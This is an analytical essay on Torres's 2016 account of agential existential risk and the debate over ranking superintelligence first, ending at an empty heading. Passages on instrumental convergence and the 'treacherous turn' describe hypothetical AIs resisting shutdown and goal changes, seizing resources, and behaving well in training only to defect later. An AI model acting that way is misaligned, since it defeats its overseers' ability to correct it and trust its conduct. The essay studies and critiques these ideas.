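# Torres on agential risks and the priority given to superintelligence

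## What Torres argued in 2016

Émile P. Torres is an American philosopher and intellectual historian who writes about human extinction. In 2016, then publishing as Phil Torres, they worked in existential risk studies, a small academic field that examines possible events that would end humanity or permanently and severely reduce its prospects. That August, Torres argued in *Agential Risks* (2016) that the field had studied only half of its subject, because scholars had written at length about the technologies that might destroy humanity but very little about who might use them.

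Torres traces the study of existential risk to a 1996 book by the philosopher John Leslie. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential definition of the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), which requires that the bad outcome "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Oxford opened a Future of Humanity Institute under Bostrom in 2005, and Cambridge followed with a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Bostrom's paper and Torres's both appeared in the Journal of Evolution and Technology, a peer-reviewed periodical. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded it in 1998 as the Journal of Transhumanism, according to *Journal History* from the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies, as the periodical is now called. Transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to outgrow the limits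 of the human body and mind, led the field in its early years.

Torres adopted a version of Bostrom's definition of existential risk and divided it into extinction risks, which would kill everyone, and stagnation risks, which would leave people in lasting deprivation, perhaps living as North Koreans do now or as people did in the Paleolithic. Torres also sorted existential risks by cause. Some are natural, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Others are by-products of industry, such as climate change and the loss of species. The rest come from the misuse of dual-use technology, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, the centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power plant can also enrich it for a bomb. Many in the field thought this last group was the most dangerous, and Torres agreed.

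### Tools need agents

Torres defines a tool as any technology that an agent could use to reach its ends. An agent is any entity that can choose its own actions, whatever its physical makeup, so a machine may qualify. A dangerous technology does harm only when an agent uses it, such as by engineering a pathogen or launching a missile. Torres calls this dependence the agent-tool coupling. An agential risk is the risk that comes from an agent able to use a powerful technology to cause an existential catastrophe, by intent or by mistake.

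Torres imagines two worlds to show why it is a mistake to look only at tools. World X has many technologies that could wipe out its dominant species, but that species is compassionate and almost never violent. World Y has only one such technology, and its inhabitants are warmongers. X looks far more dangerous if one considers only the technologies, but Torres thinks Y is clearly more likely to destroy itself, given its inhabitants.

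The comparison of the two worlds works, but partly because Torres has set each population's temperament at an extreme. If world Y lost its one weapon, its warmongers could no longer end their world, however much they wanted to. Risk here behaves like a product of two factors, weapons and the willingness to use them, and is zero if either factor is zero. So an estimate of the risk needs both factors, as Torres says. But the comparison doesn't show which factor varies more in reality or which is easier to change, and a researcher with limited time would want to know both.

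Torres (2016) addressed part of this problem that December in *Who would destroy the world?*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about man-made threats to humanity. Torres concedes that technology is more pressing to study, because it has changed dramatically while human nature has hardly changed in 30,000 years. But they argue that understanding the agents can still suggest new defenses. Someone who wants to end all suffering by ending all life will look for a weapon that leaves no survivors. Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber who wanted industrial civilization to collapse but did not want humans to go extinct, would have avoided such a weapon. Security agencies that understood which agents would want which weapons could better decide what to watch.

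### The doomsday button

Torres next distinguishes terror, which is catastrophe caused on purpose, from error, which is catastrophe caused by accident. The distinction depends on the agent's intentions, not on how bad the result is. World X has little to fear from terror because its inhabitants are gentle, but an error could still destroy it.

Torres tests for terror by asking who would deliberately press a button that would destroy humanity if everyone on Earth could reach it.

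Torres argues that fewer kinds of people than one might suspect would press a button that kills everyone, because anyone who wants human extinction must meet two conditions. They must be suicidal, or at least indifferent to their own survival, since they would die too. They must also want every other human to die. Someone who meets both conditions is an omnicidal agent in the full sense.

Most of the agents people usually worry about fail the first condition. States want to go on existing. North Korea and al-Qaeda, on Torres's reading, want to change humanity, so they need it to survive. Even suicide bombers fail the condition, because they die so that their group may live, and extinction would leave no group. In the December article, Torres adds the Irish Republican Army, which could not reclaim Northern Ireland if humanity were extinct. The conditions for stagnation are looser. An agent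 who wants civilization to collapse permanently may be suicidal, or may want everyone else dead, or neither, but not both, because that would amount to extinction.

### Five types of agent

Torres then lists five types of agent that might deliberately cause one catastrophe or the other, and puts superintelligence first. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. In Torres's reading, most authors treat it as a dangerous technology, but Torres treats it as an agent because a machine at or above the human level would make its own decisions in pursuit of its own goals. Those goals could be anything, since intelligence here means only skill at achieving one's goals. The stock example is a machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and takes people apart to use their atoms as raw material, without bearing them any ill will.

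The paperclip maker meets neither condition of the test that Torres has just set out. It is not suicidal, because it is not human and can survive killing everyone who is. Nor does it aim to kill anyone, since the deaths are a side effect of pursuing another goal. Torres never says that the test applies only to humans. This matters for the whole argument, because the two conditions make the pool of willing destroyers look so small. Very few humans would have both wishes, but a machine with enough power and no concern for people might destroy humanity in pursuit of almost any goal.

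The next type is idiosyncratic actors, people with private motives. In 1999 Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado and then killed themselves. Torres thinks they would plausibly have pressed the button, and considers this type arguably the most numerous of the five. However, it is conjecture that people who hate their classmates would also hate the species. In a footnote, Torres answers the complaint that such cases are anecdotes by arguing that once a single person can destroy the world, statistical outliers are exactly the people to study. This is a good reason to look for such people, but it doesn't show how many there are. Torres published a catalogue of individuals in 2018.

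Torres's example of an ecoterrorist is James Lee, who took hostages with a gun and explosives at the Discovery Channel's building in the Washington area in 2010. Lee wanted humans to stop having children, and demanded programs promoting this before police shot him dead. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilized everyone on Earth. Someone could end humanity this way without being suicidal, or even wanting anyone now alive to die. So although the two conditions hold for sudden, violent extinction, they are too strict for some humans as well.

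Among religious terrorists, Torres worries most about the apocalyptic ones, who believe that the world must perish in order to be saved. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo expected a third world war and tried to set it off in 1995 by releasing the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people by Torres's count. Yet its members expected to survive the war. In 1997, 39 members of the American sect Heaven's Gate killed themselves, believing that they would board an alien spacecraft, but they did not attack anyone else. Torres says that the ingredients for a creed combining suicide with omnicide already exist. That may be so, but the extinction half of the argument requires groups with such a creed, and Torres admits that no notable group has ever combined the two.

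The button test is also harder to apply than it looks. In August, Torres describes the Islamic State as having come close to advocating omnicide, citing its prophecies about a last battle in Syria. In December, Torres says the same group would hold back from using weapons of total destruction because it wants Muslims to control the Middle East. The Islamic State had both the prophecies and the territorial ambition, so whether it passes the test depends on which of the two an analyst thinks would determine its actions.

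Torres turns last to rogue states, which they do not expect to seek human extinction. Their example is one of stagnation, in which North Korea grows into a world government with absolute control over everyone until the Earth becomes unlivable. Torres also counts the worldwide imposition of Islamic or biblical law as a possible existential catastrophe, which stretches the category a good deal. Bostrom had called even a worldwide "dark age" endurable if it passed, so religious rule would qualify only if it were permanent. Torres stipulates permanence in the North Korean case but does not explain why religious rule would never end.

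The list was provisional. In the February essay *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, Torres (2016) names four types of agent and omits states. The December article also omits states but adds negative utilitarians, who think that morality aims only to minimize suffering and who might conclude that nobody should exist.

### Catastrophe by mistake

Torres expects far more agents who could cause a catastrophe by accident than agents who would do it on purpose, because few people want to end the world but everyone makes mistakes. The risk depends largely on how many people have access to dangerous technology. Demographers expected 9.3 billion people in 2050, and if even a small percentage of them kept a home biology laboratory, the chance that somebody would release a dangerous germ might become unacceptable. Professionals already make such mistakes. Staff at the US Centers for Disease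 Control and Prevention once contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with H5N1 bird flu, a strain that had killed 386 people. In the Bulletin article, Torres quantifies the risk of accidents with a calculation about 500 people who each have a doomsday button.

The button test had ruled out states as a threat, but they could still cause extinction by error. A government that hopes to win a nuclear war has to judge how many missiles it can fire before the smoke causes a nuclear winter that starves everyone, including its own people. Torres describes this as terror sliding into error. It seems a more realistic route to catastrophe than most of the deliberate ones, since it requires only ordinary ambition and a bad estimate.

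In the boldest part of the error argument, Torres maintains that a friendly superintelligence could still destroy humanity by mistake. This could happen even if researchers solved the control problem, the task of ensuring that a superintelligence does what is good for people, because a single mistake by such a powerful agent might be enough. Torres answers the natural objection that a more intelligent agent would make fewer mistakes by pointing to human history. Humans are the most intelligent animals, yet they, and no other primate, caused climate change and mass extinction and added a long list of new existential risks to the few natural ones. Torres concludes that intelligence is not strongly connected with avoiding errors, and calls this the "orthogonality thesis of fallibility".

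The history supports a weaker claim than that. Chimpanzees have not altered the climate because they lack the power to. The comparison shows that a more capable species' mistakes do more damage, but it doesn't show whether that species makes more mistakes per decision. By December, Torres was also citing studies that link general intelligence with fewer accidents and suggesting cognitive enhancement as a remedy for human error, which is hard to reconcile with the August thesis. The simpler worry about power remains, since even a very low error rate is little comfort when one error can be final.

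Torres closes by forecasting that the human types will become more common. Torres expects climate change and the loss of species to bring hunger, migration and conflict, and cites the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer for the claim that apocalyptic belief spreads when people feel their identity is under threat and see no ordinary way out. Torres also cites Pew Research Center projections that Christians and Muslims together will make up more than 60 percent of humanity by 2050. If the violent fringe keeps a constant share, its numbers will grow. The argument depends on that assumption, and Torres offers no data for it. Torres does acknowledge that the number of people on the other side will grow too.

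### "I concur"

Torres writes that many experts regard superintelligence as the greatest long-term threat to human survival, "and I concur", and does not claim that human agents are more dangerous. Torres also does not consider superintelligence neglected. The abstract states that no scholar has yet explored the agents, but in the body Torres changes this to "almost no one", with one notable exception, identified in a footnote as superintelligence. In announcing the paper, the journal's publisher, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET, 2016), likewise described superintelligence as an agent that had already received considerable attention. Torres called for equal study of agents and tools, which is compatible with giving the control problem priority over every other existential risk.

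Torres takes a sharper tone in the Bulletin article, accusing scholars of a "hardware bias" that has led them to "focus exclusively on superintelligent machines". Taken literally, this contradicts the article's opening, where Torres complains that the field has looked mostly at technologies such as nuclear weapons and genetic engineering. It also misdescribes the field's early work. When Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, he put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. The ranking was roughly by probability, and he warned against relying on it. The word "hardware" is also odd, because Torres had insisted four months earlier that a superintelligence is an agent and not merely a tool.

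A milder reading makes better sense, namely that superintelligence was the only possible agent that scholars had examined closely. This repeats the August footnote in more quotable form. In December, Torres still includes machine superintelligence among the dangerous agents and withdraws nothing about its rank. They later wrote a chapter in favor of putting it first.

### Had nobody studied the agents?

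The claim of neglect is too strong even with the exemption for superintelligence. The astronomer Martin Rees, later a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, had used the same pair of terms thirteen years before. Rees (2003), in *Our final hour*, has one chapter on "terror and error" and another on "Perpetrators and palliatives". In an article written as the book came out, Rees imagined "millions of independent fingers" on the button of a doomsday machine, and warned that one person's irrationality or mistake could doom everyone. He worried about fanatics and embittered loners. Rees had therefore already used the image of the button, separated malice from accident, and described something close to the idiosyncratic actor. Torres credits Rees with the distinction in the February essay, but no longer does so by August.

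In *The future of violence*, Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the legal site Lawfare, and Gabriella Blum, a Harvard law professor, describe a world in which cheap technology lets individuals attack almost anyone from almost anywhere (Wittes and Blum, 2015). The book covers the spread of offensive capability, vulnerability and defense, then privacy, jurisdiction and government. Wittes and Blum ask how a state can govern such a world, but not which people would want to end it, so their book leaves most of Torres's gap open. Torres cites it only for the idea that new technology may undermine the social contract.

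A chapter in one of the field's own handbooks, co-edited by Bostrom, is more awkward for Torres. Ackerman and Potter's *Catastrophic nuclear terrorism* (2008) examined terrorists' motivations as well as their capabilities. Torres's references include two other chapters from the same handbook.

Terrorism specialists had been studying the question even longer, although they too complain of neglect. In *Assessing the Risk of Islamist Terrorists Using Human Vectors*, Bale, Hynes and Reidy (2019) cite studies of the motives for nuclear terrorism from as early as 1987, but they also show that other authors gave the subject little space. One book on biological violence, for example, spends two pages on terrorists' general motives for using such weapons. They call mass-casualty terrorism a problem of demand before it is one of supply, since a weapon that no violent group wants poses no terrorist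 threat. This is close to Torres's argument about tools and agents, and it supports the weaker claim that researchers had studied weapons far more than the people who might use them. Torres's contribution was to sort those people by whether they would want extinction or only collapse, and to include a machine in the same list of agents.

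## The case for putting superintelligence first

Torres lists a superintelligent machine alongside bombers and apocalyptic sects as a dangerous agent. On the superintelligence-first view, the machine belongs in a separate category, and the control problem deserves priority over every other existential risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made an early and full case for this view in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He called the challenge of smarter-than-human intelligence "probably the single most dangerous risk we face".

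In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) used the image of a button ten years before Torres did. He wrote that few people would push a button they clearly knew would cause a global catastrophe. He worried about people who confidently believe the button does something else. AI researchers might build a powerful program from techniques that work, without understanding how they combine, and expect it to be friendly. In Torres's terms this is a catastrophe of error, in which a machine kills people because of a human mistake. The argument therefore doesn't require anyone to want humanity to die.

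### Why almost any goal could be dangerous

The machine doesn't need to have that as a goal either. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends two theses that together explain why. According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, meaning the goals that it pursues for their own sake. An AI could be extremely good at planning and have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

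The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate goals. The sand counter cannot count if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it places no value on its own existence. It will count less sand if someone changes its goal, so it has a reason to resist that too. More computers, energy and raw material would let it count faster and check its results. People need the same resources and might interfere, so it would have reasons to get rid of them, like Torres's paperclip maker.

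Both theses claim less than they seem to. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones companies are likely to build. Bostrom says an AI has reason to preserve itself when its goals extend some way into the future, so an AI that wanted only to answer the current question would have much less reason to seize power. He also lists exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own goals so that trading partners will trust it. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which premises of the argument he denied, Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". Few critics need to deny that, and the harder question is whether engineers can reliably give an AI the goals they intend.

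Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody can build a superintelligence safely with anything like present methods. Soares explained why in a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Developers grow modern AIs more than they craft them. They write the procedure that adjusts a huge network to fit its training data, but they barely understand the network that results. Soares compares this with evolution. A taste for sugar and fat led early humans to eat well, but it stopped doing so once people could make foods like Oreos. Natural selection favored people who reproduced, yet their descendants invented birth control. Training might likewise leave an AI with drives that match its developers' wishes only while it has few options. A superintelligence with such drives would rearrange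 the world for its own purposes, and people would die as a side effect.

The comparison with evolution shows that this kind of mismatch can happen, but it is a single case, and developers can examine and correct their products, a process evolution lacked. Soares replies that developers correct them poorly. He cites chatbots that fed users' delusions, even though the developers tried to prevent it and the chatbots would recommend sleep if asked.

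### Why there may be no second attempt

The main reason to treat a superintelligence differently from a weapon is that a capable agent, unlike a bomb, looks for another route when somebody blocks the first one. Intelligence can also produce weapons. Humans had poor claws and teeth, but they overcame lions by inventing weapons that lions could not understand. Yudkowsky wrote that people who think of intelligence as book learning may suppose that it is no match for a gun, "as if guns had grown on trees". But he also recognized that the danger depends heavily on the size of the gap between machine and human intelligence. A machine only as able as a very gifted person would be little more dangerous than "a hostile human genius", and would belong on Torres's list as one agent among several.

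Yudkowsky expected a much larger gap, and thought it might open suddenly. He compared an AI that improves itself with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Let *k* be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If *k* is 0.9994, one improvement starts a series, 1 + *k* + *k*² and so on, that adds up to 1/(1 − *k*), or about 1,700 improvements. If *k* is 1.0006, the series grows without limit. The equivalent figure for neutrons in Fermi's reactor was 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. A tiny change in *k* can therefore determine whether an AI project stalls or keeps accelerating. The analogy can't show that *k* would exceed 1 for an AI, or stay above 1 as the easier improvements ran out. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no precise calculation, but he still considered sharp jumps the most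 likely outcome.

If AI makes a sudden jump in intelligence, the first system to cross the threshold may settle everyone's future. An unfriendly one could wipe out humanity, and a friendly one could stop any hostile successor, so somebody would have to get it "right on the first try". If progress is slower, a majority of friendly AIs might keep a few bad ones in check, and researchers could learn from accidents. Yudkowsky was willing to switch to relying on a friendly majority if no jump came, but he preferred to prepare for the harder case of a jump because that preparation would also help if progress was slower.

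Testing might not reveal the problem beforehand. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is too strong for anyone to resist. It need not have planned this from the start. An AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy might do excellent work for years, until it became able to put electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain. Soares makes a similar point about today's chatbots. Their helpfulness doesn't show whether they care about the right things or have odd drives that happen to overlap with those things, because either kind of AI would look helpful in training.

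That makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If good behavior cannot count against it, bad behavior should count as evidence for it only where the two accounts predict different things. Soares accepts this and looks for such cases among the strange failures. Those failures show that developers have imperfect control, but they fall far short of showing that a more capable system would kill everyone.

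The philosopher Nicholas Agar took the opposite view in *Don't worry about superintelligence* (2016), published in the same volume of the same journal as Torres's paper. Agar accepted that some risk exists, but thought it rational to assume that people would solve the problem, and wrong to delay the benefits of AI for fear of very improbable outcomes. His optimism seems reasonable if progress is gradual. However, engineers have usually solved hard problems by failing at them first, and Yudkowsky argues that with superintelligence they may not get a second try.

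### Would success reduce the other risks?

Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, gives superintelligence priority because more powerful minds have larger effects, so more is at stake. He adds that this does not mean superintelligence is near. But priority also depends on timing, so even a grave risk may not deserve to come first. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, allows that some other dangerous technology might destroy humanity before superintelligence arrives, in which case people who had worked only on the control problem would not have prepared for the catastrophe that occurred.

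Yudkowsky gave an answer to this in 2008, based on the order in which technologies arrive. He compared AI with molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom and could produce terrible weapons. He argued that a friendly superintelligence would help people manage nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not help anyone make an AI friendly, and the fast computers it made possible would make it easier to build an AI without understanding it. So he wanted friendly AI to come first, other things being equal.

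An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that last condition. Suppose humanity has a 50 percent chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence and an 80 percent chance of surviving nanotechnology without help, and that a friendly superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. Facing superintelligence first gives a 50 percent chance of surviving both. Facing nanotechnology first gives 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. But if the extra years of research raised the chance of surviving superintelligence to 70 percent, facing nanotechnology first would give 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent. The order Yudkowsky preferred is better only if delay does little to improve the chance of surviving superintelligence.

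Many people who fear superintelligence now favor delay. In 2008 Yudkowsky said that he would "certainly not argue" for restricting the use of supercomputers in AI research. By 2023 he wanted an international treaty backed by military force. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published a widely read scenario of AI disaster in 2025, proposes postponing superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This position still treats superintelligence as the greatest danger, but in the meantime people would have to deal with engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers without the help it might offer.

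The view has also broadened beyond the problem of controlling AI. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, ranks the challenges from advanced AI as the most pressing facing humanity. It argues that AIs able to replace human workers could also automate AI research, and so transform society within decades or less. It estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important of these problems, far fewer than work on climate change. Its list of existential dangers includes both humanity losing control to AIs and a dangerous group using AI to gain and keep unprecedented power. A perfectly obedient AI would make such a group more dangerous, so this view puts AI first without putting the control problem first, and it can include the human agents Torres describes.

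### Torres's argument from ungovernable weapons

By then, Torres had given their own reason for putting the control problem first, which starts from those human agents. Yudkowsky's chapter helps explain the connection. He sorted strategies for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. Some need only one well-funded group, some need a majority, and some fail if a single person defects. He considered the last kind unworkable. If many small groups can each destroy the world, restraint works only if it is unanimous, so Torres needed a strategy that didn't rely on it.

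Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, a chapter in a collection edited by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, argues that dual-use technologies are giving groups and individuals outside government unprecedented power to attack. In an interview, *Torres on Existential Risk, Omnicidal Agents and Superintelligence* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher, who had discussed Bostrom's case for doom with some irony on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), asked Torres why people shouldn't just stop creating dangerous technologies. A complete halt would need the unanimity that Yudkowsky thought impossible, and would deprive people of the benefits of dual-use technology. Partial limits are easier. Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling enriched uranium, without persuading every would-be bomber to give up. Torres's premise is therefore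 strongest for weapons whose ingredients are cheap and common.

Some scholars had proposed that states respond by becoming a little "less liberal" and watching their citizens on a large scale. Danaher raised the problem of false positives, which is severe when the people sought are very rare. If there were 1,000 would-be destroyers among eight billion people, a system that judged 99.9 percent of people correctly would catch 999 of them but also flag about eight million innocent people, some 8,000 for each real threat. No police force could investigate them all fairly. If the police detained them without investigating, surveillance would produce the kind of oppressive government that Torres counts as an existential risk when it is permanent.

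Torres objects to surveillance on other grounds. The technologies that empower small groups also weaken the state's ability to enforce its laws, so the state is losing its power to act on what it sees. Yudkowsky's observation that attack usually needs less sophistication than defense supports this; guns, for example, came centuries before bulletproof vests. But states can buy new technology too, and cameras, databases and AI have made it much cheaper to watch a population. Torres's argument works only if attackers gain more from new technology than governments do, which may be true of engineered germs but not of most other weapons.

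Torres concludes from these premises that the only plausible escape, as far as we can now see, is a "supersingleton". Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with one decision-maker at the top, and in Torres's version a friendly superintelligence runs it under a "post-singularity social contract". Since an unfriendly superintelligence would be a disaster, the control problem becomes urgent. Torres's argument differs from Yudkowsky's in recommending that we solve this problem even if nobody would otherwise build a superintelligence, as a way to protect people from each other.

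Bostrom considers a similar predicament in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, and supposes that one of them is black, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He argues that continued technological development may make devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become much stronger. He attributes part of the danger to a small "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilization even if doing so harmed them greatly, and who closely resemble Torres's omnicidal agents. Bostrom describes universal surveillance as one possible remedy and says that the hypothesis gives a reason for it, though perhaps not a sufficient one. This remedy requires stronger institutions, which Torres thinks the spread of technology is making impossible.

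Danaher asked why anyone would advocate something as fantastical as a friendly superintelligence, and whether giving up technology would be any more fantastical. A friendly superintelligence has the advantage that a single project could in principle build it. But everyone else would have to refrain from building an unfriendly one first, and from using a doomsday weapon in the meantime. Torres proposed this solution because such universal restraint is lacking, yet it would require that restraint for at least some years. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2016 paper, in which Torres warned that even a friendly superintelligence might destroy humanity by mistake. A machine that governs everyone would have more opportunities than any other agent to make that mistake.

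### From advocate to critic

Torres abandoned the outlook behind the chapter soon after publishing it. By their own account in *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'* (2023), an essay for Truthdig, nearly all their research over the previous decade had promoted longtermism, the view that shaping the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Their doubts began in 2018, when they read *Here Be Dragons* by the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström. Häggström imagines a lunatic somewhere in Germany who is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of success. A president who took Bostrom's arithmetic about future lives literally might decide to kill everyone in Germany to stop him. The lunatic is the sort of person Torres had urged the field to study, but the greater danger in the example comes from the people trying to stop him. Torres broke with longtermism publicly in December 2019.

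In the 2023 essay, Torres cites Bostrom's surveillance proposal as a warning sign and attacks Yudkowsky's treaty for risking nuclear war. They also reject the promise that an AI with the right values would grant people immortality and a techno-utopia. The essay is a polemic, and Torres does not mention in it that they once proposed putting a machine in charge of the world. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru urge researchers to stop trying to build an all-purpose artificial mind and instead build systems for well-defined tasks, which people can test for safety. A history of the field by Beard and Torres (2024) traces the field's first phase to an "explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview" and describes a later phase that draws on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy.

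Torres no longer accepts the ranking they endorsed in 2016. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) names synthetic biology, nuclear weapons "and possibly ASI" (artificial superintelligence) as sources of extinction risk. Torres is "quite skeptical" of the belief that AI will probably kill everyone, and regards the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario as mostly science fiction. Their reason is that each added detail makes a story more believable but less likely to be true. Yudkowsky gave the same warning about his own scenarios in 2008. This is a good objection to a detailed forecast, but it has less force against the general claim that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would find some way to win.

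Torres also holds that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. Longtermists have estimated that the universe could hold at least 10<sup>58</sup> future people, which makes even a tiny risk of extinction outweigh almost anything else. Torres gives no weight to people who will never exist, but this alone would not remove superintelligence from the top of the list. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about one in ten over a century. If that catastrophe killed eight billion people, the expected toll would be 800 million deaths, without counting anyone unborn. To reject the priority, Torres has to think the probability is much lower than Ord does.

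## Replies that point to powerful people and institutions

Torres hoped that their 2016 paper would found a subfield, but few people replied to it. One who did was Alexey Turchin, a Russian researcher on global risks. He thought that Torres's five types left out some important agents, and in *The map of agents which may create x-risks* (2016) he added superpowers, which had created most of the global risks of the twentieth century, and corporations, which were leading the work on human-level AI. He also added people who might build a doomsday weapon to blackmail the world, perhaps for a cause they thought good, and people who might risk civilization for their own benefit by running a dangerous experiment. His list even included people who work to prevent existential risks, because they might fail to prevent an obvious danger, cause a small catastrophe to avert a large one, or publicize an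 idea that inspires a terrorist.

Hardly any of these agents want humanity to die. Torres had looked for people who do and asked what would happen once they got the means, whereas Turchin's superpowers already have the means. Turchin marked the superpowers in red on the map, and marked in yellow the groups he considered willing but unable to end the world. The yellow groups included the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which thinks the planet would be better off without people. It doesn't belong there because, as Torres had pointed out, it rejects violence and coercion.

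Turchin expected the number of dangerous agents to grow and then collapse. At first only superpowers would be able to destroy humanity, then smaller and smaller groups, until millions of people had biotechnology labs at home. In the end only one agent would remain, a superintelligent AI. He thought that once so many people have the means, only their number will matter, whatever their exact motives.

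That goes too far, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a million people have home labs, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 63 percent. Cutting either the number of labs or each owner's chance of causing a catastrophe to a tenth would lower this to just under 10 percent. Turchin recommended both fewer agents and more moral and intelligent ones. A reader of his post saw that the first recommendation could lead to a world government, and objected that such a government would be one of the biggest existential risks, because people find out which policies work by comparing countries. The objection applies equally to the single machine ruler that Torres proposed three years later.

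Steven Umbrello of the IEET, the institute that had published Torres's paper, responded more warmly. Umbrello (2018), in *Phil Torres's Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, reviewed a textbook in which Torres gave agential risk a good deal of space, and called the topic "a welcome and novel inclusion". In the review's abstract, Umbrello ranked the book as by far the most engaging and comprehensive introduction to the field. His one specific complaint was about the word "posthuman", which transhumanists and posthumanists use in contrary senses. The review is praise from a colleague and does not test the argument. Torres later dated the framework to 2018, when they published two more papers on it.

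### Could studying these people help them?

Turchin's worry about inspiring terrorists applies to Torres's own work. Bostrom (2011) named this problem in *Information Hazards*, defining an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading "true information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". A paper on who might destroy the world and what they might use could pose such a risk.

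Torres took this up in one of the 2018 papers, in the journal *Futures*, with the subtitle "An unavoidable but dangerous topic?" According to FJehn (2026), in *Who shapes global risk?*, the paper's reason for studying these people is again that understanding their motives helps others stop them. Some future weapon might be so cheap and destructive that nobody could control access to it, and understanding the people who might want it could then be the only defense left.

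The strength of this reason depends on the kind of information. In 2016 Torres advised scholars to be watchful around April 19. The siege of a religious sect at Waco, Texas, ended on that date in 1993, and Timothy McVeigh bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City on the same date in 1995. A warning like that helps the police and gives extremists no new information, since they chose the anniversary. Torres's speculation about which weapons would suit a radical environmentalist is riskier, although at least one such group, the Gaia Liberation Front, had already compared the methods.

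Fame may be a bigger hazard than technical detail. According to Torres, the Columbine killers wanted their attack to be as spectacular as McVeigh's. A catalogue of people who wished to end humanity, such as Torres's other 2018 paper, could give the next such person a similar model. Researchers could avoid much of this danger by describing motives without naming the killers. They would lose little by leaving out the names, because the police need to recognize a pattern rather than a famous person.

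### Malevolent people in power

In 2016 Torres briefly imagined a demagogue who takes over a benevolent world government and turns it into a tyranny. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann made this kind of person the main subject of *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They use "malevolent" for people who score very high on at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), psychopathy (callousness and little guilt), and sadism (enjoying other people's pain). Everyone has these traits to some degree, but few people would kill old friends to consolidate their power, as Stalin did.

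Such people are dangerous because they often get into positions of power. Many crave power, and their traits may help them win it. Althaus later told a reader that he was less interested in omnicidal agents than in people who would make the long-term future worse if they had enough influence, partly because he thought the latter were probably much more common. Hitler, Mao and Stalin would not have wanted to destroy the world, but they did enormous harm. Althaus also knew of no estimate of how many omnicidal agents exist.

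Althaus's preference is reasonable even without such an estimate. A malevolent ruler already commands an army and a treasury, while an omnicidal loner would first have to obtain a weapon. But a ruler who wants subjects to dominate is unlikely to cause extinction on purpose. The existential risk from such a ruler is mostly stagnation, or a war that escalates beyond the ruler's control.

The evidence that personality makes the difference is suggestive at best. Althaus and Baumann concede that political instability or extremist ideology might explain the atrocities better, and that historians may look harder for malevolence in leaders who did great harm. They reply that some people who rose within fairly autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, governed much better than Hitler, Mao or Stalin. But observers may likewise judge Gorbachev's character by what he did.

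Althaus and Baumann think advanced AI would increase the harm that dangerous leaders could do. A reckless person in charge of an AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions. A dictator might rule forever if he had an obedient AI and the technology to live on as a computer copy of his mind.

They propose that psychologists develop tests of malevolence that candidates cannot cheat, and that institutions use them to screen heads of government and chief executives. But a malevolent ruler would never agree to take such a test and might use it to disqualify rivals. Screening would work best in countries that can already hold their leaders to account. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* rates the field "Sometimes recommended" because the group knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top problems.

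### Agents of doom

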